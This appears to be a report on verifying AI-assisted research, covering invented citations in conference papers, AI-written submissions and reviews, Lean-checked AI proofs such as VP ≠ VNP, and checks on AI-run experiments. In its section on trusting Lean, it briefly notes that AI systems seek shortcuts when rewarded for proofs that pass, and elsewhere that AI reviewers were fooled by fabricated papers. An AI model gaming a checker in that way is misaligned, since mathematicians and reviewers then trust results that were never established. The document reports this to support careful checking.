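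Some authors seem not to have read their own tables. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain placeholders or unfinished results. In one, the captions say that all values are simulated and "should be replaced by actual experimental outputs". A preprint on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before review, reports success rates of up to 100% in its abstract, but the caption of the table behind those numbers describes them as a planning scenario, not measured results.

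Shah found these with an automated search and checked them by hand. He cautions that such statements don't show whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to mislead anyone. A reviewer could spot the problem just by reading the captions, so these papers would have been a good test of whether reviewers do if Shah hadn't told the organizers about them.

### Invented references

AI models sometimes cite works that do not exist. These invented references are less serious than wrong results, but researchers can check references against databases and count the invented ones in thousands of papers that reviewers accepted.

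GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Its program flags references it can't find online, and a staff member then checks them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references, including one whose first author is "Firstname Lastname". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a separate analysis of the list, counts 53 affected papers, each of which had three to five reviewers.

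GPTZero sells the program it used and is now working with ICLR to check submissions, so it benefits from concern about the problem. It says the program catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but says only that the rate of false alarms is "higher". After GPTZero published the list, one paper's research team explained that it had made a mistake in generating the reference and supplied the real work it had meant to cite.

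In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe compared about 742,000 references from three language-processing conferences with databases of real papers. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but a check by hand confirmed an invented reference in only 295. The check confirmed one in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all of those with nine or more. Most false alarms came from software misreading the PDF or from slight differences in titles.

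Other audits also had many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of genuine references as invented. A conference that rejected papers because of an automatic flag would therefore punish many innocent authors.

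Two more audits cover several conferences. *GhostCite* (2026) analyzed 2.2 million references from leading AI and security venues. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem used a program they have released for free and counted only references that cite nonexistent works or give substantially wrong author lists.

| Audit | Papers checked | Accepted papers with invented references |
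|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | About 1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 from AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 1.07% (includes invalid references) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5% at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, with at least two each |

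The two estimates for NeurIPS 2025 differ about fivefold. GPTZero published only references its staff had confirmed were invented, and says it found hundreds more, while Russinovich and colleagues counted references that were "likely" invented. The number of invented references is therefore uncertain, but the rate did increase. Sakai and colleagues used the same method in both years and found a rate more than nine times as high in 2025.

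### How many invented references reviewers remove

An audit of accepted papers can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out what reviewers caught. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, came closer. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and avoided deciding which individual references were invented. Instead, they counted references whose titles matched nothing in several databases. The share was stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the rate of ordinary mistakes and attributed only the later increase to AI:

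invented references = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the earlier rate

Four collections of papers contained an estimated 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. They were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones.

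Zhao and colleagues then followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions. The estimate somewhat understates how much reviewers catch, because the sample excludes preprints that journals rejected altogether.

This doesn't show that reviewers have become less careful. Invented references were rare before 2023, so reviewers had little reason to look for them, and the median paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample has 39 references. In the simple model, d rose for a kind of defect whose h was probably always low. Fixing the problem doesn't have to involve more reviewing. Russinovich and colleagues' scan cost about four cents a paper in one case, and people would have to check only what it flagged.

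Authors and readers could also do more. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 41.5% of 94 researchers said they copy reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% said they would do nothing about a suspicious reference.

Reviewers and researchers disagree about how much an invented reference should count against a paper. The NeurIPS board argued that it doesn't necessarily invalidate the research. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, replies that authors who let an AI supply references without checking them don't prioritize getting the facts right. That suspicion is reasonable, but none of these audits tested whether papers with invented references also have more errors in their results. Zhao and colleagues note that their method can't detect a subtler problem, where a paper cites a real work for a claim the work doesn't make.

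### More submissions and AI-written reviews

The main research track at NeurIPS received 12,343 submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), an increase of 75%. (GPTZero says submissions rose by more than 220% from 2020 to 2025, but its own figures, 9,467 and 21,575, give 128%.) NeurIPS was growing before AI tools became common, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

*Organization Science*, a management journal, has better evidence on the cause. In *More Versus Better*, its editors (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to early 2026. Submissions rose 42% between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The editors scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and found that submissions with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the growth. They also cite a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, in which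 researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who didn't.

Editors stopped most of the AI-written papers before they reached a reviewer. *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you* quotes a finding that editors' rate of rejecting papers without review was nearly 30 percentage points higher for papers with more than 30% AI text than for other papers. Editors invited revisions of only 3.2% of papers with at least 70% AI text, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI text. This screening protects reviewers but takes editors' time, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired".

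arXiv screens papers too, though less thoroughly than a journal. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected by its moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, but that 78.8% of all invented references still got through.

Reviewers use AI as well. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*. The editors found that AI-written reviews were harder to read and covered fewer topics, with more about theory and less about data. This is the most direct evidence that review quality has fallen. But the editors measured quality by readability and by counting words such as "sample" and "regression", which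 doesn't show how many errors the reviews caught. Reviews that pay less attention to data would plausibly catch fewer errors in it.

Letting AI make the decisions would create different problems. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer that agreed with ICLR's 2025 decisions about as well as two NeurIPS committees had agreed with each other, with a balanced accuracy of 66% in both cases. But it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. The automated reviewer is therefore too lenient for a conference with too many submissions.

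Another AI reviewer was just as lenient toward papers that people had rejected, but less lenient toward papers by AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), it accepted 52% of rejected ICLR papers, 41% of papers by Anthropic's Claude Code and 13% of papers by OpenAI's Codex. AI reviewers can also be fooled on purpose. In an experiment in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

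### A ban on AI-written text

The strictest rule so far applied to the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The organizers checked all 969 submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

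To check for false accusations, the organizers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and it found no AI text. They also had a model edit or rewrite passages from ten of those papers in 12 ways, and Pangram flagged the forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones. Its scores depend heavily on passage length. When it checked passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90% AI, compared with only 12.7% when it checked passages of about 100 words. The organizers used the shorter passages, which makes false accusations less likely but misses more AI writing.

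To appeal, authors had to supply a version history showing what they had written before using AI and how they had checked its edits. This resembles the workflow records that made Luo and colleagues' audits more accurate, but the NeurIPS records are used to judge who wrote the text, not whether the paper is correct. The organizers defend the rule because submitting AI text leaves reviewers to verify it. That is a reason to limit what reviewers must read, even if the rule doesn't help them find errors.

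## Checking AI-written proofs and experiments

Peer reviewers mostly have to trust that the authors did what a paper describes. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous conjectures, so mathematicians could be sure that a theorem was true before any of them understood why.

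### What Lean verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI use a program called Lean. An author gives Lean definitions, a statement and a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few axioms, which are assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof. One exception is the word "sorry", which authors write where a proof is still missing. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) calls it a universal proof because Lean accepts it in place of any proof.

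Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. As Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a verified proof establishes the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. A person still has to compare that statement with the theorem. The result that no fraction squares to 2, which Benjamin Friedman formalizes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), shows how the two can fail to match. In the table, ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upward and ℚ for the fractions.

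| Formal statement | What it means | Can Lean accept a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ a b : ℕ, a * a ≠ 2 * (b * b)` | False, because a = 0 and b = 0 break it | No |
| `∀ a b : ℕ, (a / b) * (a / b) ≠ 2` | No whole number squares to 2 | Yes |
| `¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2` | No fraction squares to 2 | Yes |

The middle version looks most like a textbook, but Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 7 / 5 is 1 rather than 1.4. The statement is therefore trivially true, because 0 and 1 have squares below 2 and every larger whole number has a square of at least 4. An AI system could prove it in a line or two, Lean would accept the proof, and a paper could claim that "the irrationality of the square root of 2 is checked in Lean".

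Lean protects against a misstatement that makes a theorem too strong and therefore false, because nobody can prove it and the author will find out. It doesn't protect against one that makes the theorem too weak. Checking a formal statement for this error is much like judging the AI-written assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where programmers accepted about half of the incorrect ones. Mathematicians reading a theorem in their own field should do better, and an experiment with planted misstatements could measure by how much.

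A formal statement is easier to check when it uses only standard definitions from Mathlib, the shared library that Lean's users maintain, and harder when the author has to define the subject first. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Claude could formalize the clever part of a well-known proof without much trouble. The hard part was showing that a computer can combine a few simple operations quickly, a step "so painfully obviously true" that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier write-up. Proving this in Lean requires formal definitions of a computer and of "quickly", and a person has to read those definitions as well as the theorem.

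### How far to trust the checker

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it said solved 372 open problems. Friedman reports that its models worked on each result for an average of three hours. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. The next day, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

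About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but it includes only errors found so far, and few people have read these papers closely.

There are reasons to doubt the Lean code too. The kernel is a program, and it has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. AI systems also look for shortcuts when training rewards them for a proof that passes. Xena concludes that Lean code is important evidence, but that people should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. As of mid-November, nobody had run such tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

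Believing a theorem because Lean verified it is, as Friedman objects, "basically an appeal to authority", but mathematicians relied on authority long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow lists several landmark results whose proofs he gave up on fully understanding, and writes that sometimes one has to trust the authors and the people who have hopefully read the paper. With Lean, people trust a small program that anyone can run again, plus a statement much shorter than the proof, instead of unknown readers.

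### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant and the permanent are two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas add up a product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, and they differ only in the signs. There is a fast method for computing the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent if only additions and multiplications are allowed. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

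Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) gives their sizes: 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean from Anthropic, and 440,000 lines of Lean from OpenAI. Anthropic's theorem is that a computation of the permanent of an n × n table needs at least this many steps:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

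Here c is a fixed positive number and the logarithm has base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. But the exponent grows so slowly that, if c were 1, it would reach 3 only when n was about 134 million. The best known method takes around 2^n steps, so there is still a huge gap between it and the theorem's lower bound.

Two days after the release, no mathematician had fully checked the proof, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). 新智元 says a person would still have to check that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, with no condition missing and no definition changed. Two companies wrote formal versions of the same conjecture, so an accidental misstatement would leave the conjecture open only if it occurred in both, for example through a mistaken definition taken from the same source.

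Experts could describe the method within a day, at very different levels of detail. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of a matrix and the other with diagonalization, an old technique for building an object that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, begins a similar description with "From what little I understand so far". Aaronson expects the diagonalization to explain how the proofs get around one known obstacle to such results, and writes of another obstacle that there is probably a story to tell but "I don't know how to tell it yet".

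Researchers have so far learned mostly from the theorem, not the proof. For example, the theorem answers the question that Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research program, set out to answer. The proof uses essentially none of that program's methods, and Fortnow could not say what this means for the program's future. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%. Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist, as reported in 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, that the result went far beyond earlier techniques but that mathematicians still had to work out how widely the new tools apply. A Lean certificate isn't enough to answer that question, because someone has to understand the proof.

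### Five pages on invariant subspaces

Anthropic's next result was much easier to read. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around. The space here is a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions. A subspace, such as a plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator moves every point in it to a point in it, and closed if it contains every point that its own points get arbitrarily close to. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space must have a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. On December 2 Anthropic published a counterexample by Claude in a five-page paper, which Antipov (2026) covered in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research").

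*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the paper claiming the counterexample and improved its presentation. It also reports that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction within four days. The audit also shows what people must do to check a Lean proof.

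The auditors mainly wanted to know whether the formal statement used the right kind of space. In the 1980s, mathematicians had found such operators on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces because they have distances but not necessarily angles. If the Lean statement had allowed any Banach space, Lean would still have accepted the proof, but the result would have been forty years old. The auditors expanded every definition in the statement and found that it does require a Hilbert space.

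The auditors then deliberately removed the word "closed". Without it, the theorem would be that some operator has only the two trivial invariant subspaces, which is false. For any operator T and any point x other than the origin, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself. This subspace contains more than the origin, but it can't be the whole space, because an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space can't be built from a countable list of points in this way. So every operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace, though perhaps not a closed one. Lean correctly rejected Anthropic's proof for the altered statement and accepted the auditors' proof that the altered statement is false.

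The audit also ran the proof through three separately written kernels, which guards against a bug in any one of them, and found no "sorry" and only the three standard axioms. The audit page names no author, which matters little for these steps because anyone can repeat them. It matters more for the judgment that the statement matches the problem, which readers can either trust or make for themselves, since the statement is only a few lines long.

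The theorem also contradicts two preprints from 2023. Each must contain an error, but the Lean proof doesn't show where.

### Euler, Navier–Stokes and Riemann

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results from November by how well people have "digested" them. All three have Lean proofs, so the ranking does not reflect how certain the results are.

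The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with a lot of help from AI, that such a fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time with no outside force. People can read their proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, is "technically human-readable". Tao finds its strategy broadly clear because it follows one of the routes that experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. But the paper still needs a properly written version.

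Alpöge used one of Anthropic's internal models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions that govern the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous amount of Lean code, so mathematicians have to extract the strategy from the code before they can learn anything from it. A first look suggests that the proof draws on the full power of the Langlands program, a vast network of results linking number theory to other fields. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to understand the proof, but notes that they can at least ask its human author.

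Being able to ask a person about a proof seems to help readers understand it. When Alpöge and Buckmaster published earlier results on fluids in September, Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao (2026) called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking arguments that had significant AI input into an acceptable form, but outside events still forced them to publish much earlier than planned.

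A few days before that, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the Navier–Stokes problem was valuable mostly for the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. The November fluid results are some evidence against this fear, since both have a strategy experts can follow. The Riemann proof fits the fear better, at least until somebody can explain how the proof works.

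### Checked but not understood

Even before Lean, people could check a proof without understanding it. In 1985 Fortnow, then a new graduate student, spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

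In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. An AI system can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, so the difference matters more. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes was an answer but not yet a solution.

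The word "solution" may be too strict, since other people can build on a theorem as soon as they know it is true. But reports from experts who tried to read the proofs support the distinction. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the Unique Games Conjecture, gave a two-hour public talk on OpenAI's proof of it on November 4, four weeks after the release. Her abstract, which appears in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic*, describes the write-up as not especially readable for human mathematicians, although a Lean version had been available from the start. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that a nearly 100-page paper on six-dimensional spheres, written with Claude, was "so poorly written".

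Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, is more positive about a proof that improves on Yuen's own 2016 theorem. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because of its Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it and found the accompanying record of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Yuen could already see, though, that the proof started where the 2016 paper had stopped and got further with tricks that experts in neighboring fields probably know. A specialist can evidently learn something quite quickly from an AI's proof that extends the specialist's own work.

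Some researchers make sure they understand an AI-written proof before they publish it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, which had been an open problem for decades. By their account, quoted by Aaronson, the main ideas came entirely from an OpenAI model, and they carefully verified the argument before simplifying it. This takes more of the authors' time, but readers get a proof that three people can explain. With Fermat's Last Theorem, experts had understood the proof for about three decades and could already teach it when Anthropic had Claude formalize it in 13 million lines of Lean, which made the proof more certain.

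### Experiments have no proof checker

A proof checker can certify a claim that nobody understands, but only if somebody can state the claim formally. Most claims in machine learning are about how trained systems behave, which no one can derive from axioms. An experiment can at best support such a claim, and how well it does so depends on the code, the data, the measure of success and whether the result holds elsewhere.

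In some experiments, a computer can check nearly everything that matters. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Timing the code and running the checks can confirm a speedup, so a person has little left to interpret.

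Anthropic's automated research project of April 2026 set agents a more open question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

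share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean scoring 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, with computing costs of about $18,000. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so these results don't establish who was better per hour.

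People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The rubric defines what counts as success, much as the formal statement does in Lean. But a correct proof of the right statement holds wherever its conditions do, while a high score in one setup doesn't guarantee a high score in another. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products. So the 97% can be accurate even though the agents had not found a generally reliable way to supervise stronger models. Discovering this required another experiment on larger models, because checking the agents' arithmetic could not have revealed it.

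Rerunning an experiment is the closest equivalent to checking a proof in Lean. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later, so journals could have agents rerun papers' code routinely. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the code tests the paper's claim. For example, Sakana's AI-written workshop paper had overlapping training and test data, and rerunning its code would have reproduced that flaw along with the results.

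Programs could check for some of these flaws, for instance by searching the training data for test examples or comparing the numbers in a table with the experiment's logs. People would then have to judge only the rest, such as whether a baseline is fair or a result is too good to be true. They would need records of the work to do this well, since the audits that Luo and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing when given only the manuscript.

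Results with no fixed measure of success are the hardest to check. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, had taken an unproductive detour, and asked several models for a better next step. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers in general. Researchers could test whether the judge favors Claude by comparing the same suggestions without knowing which came from a model.
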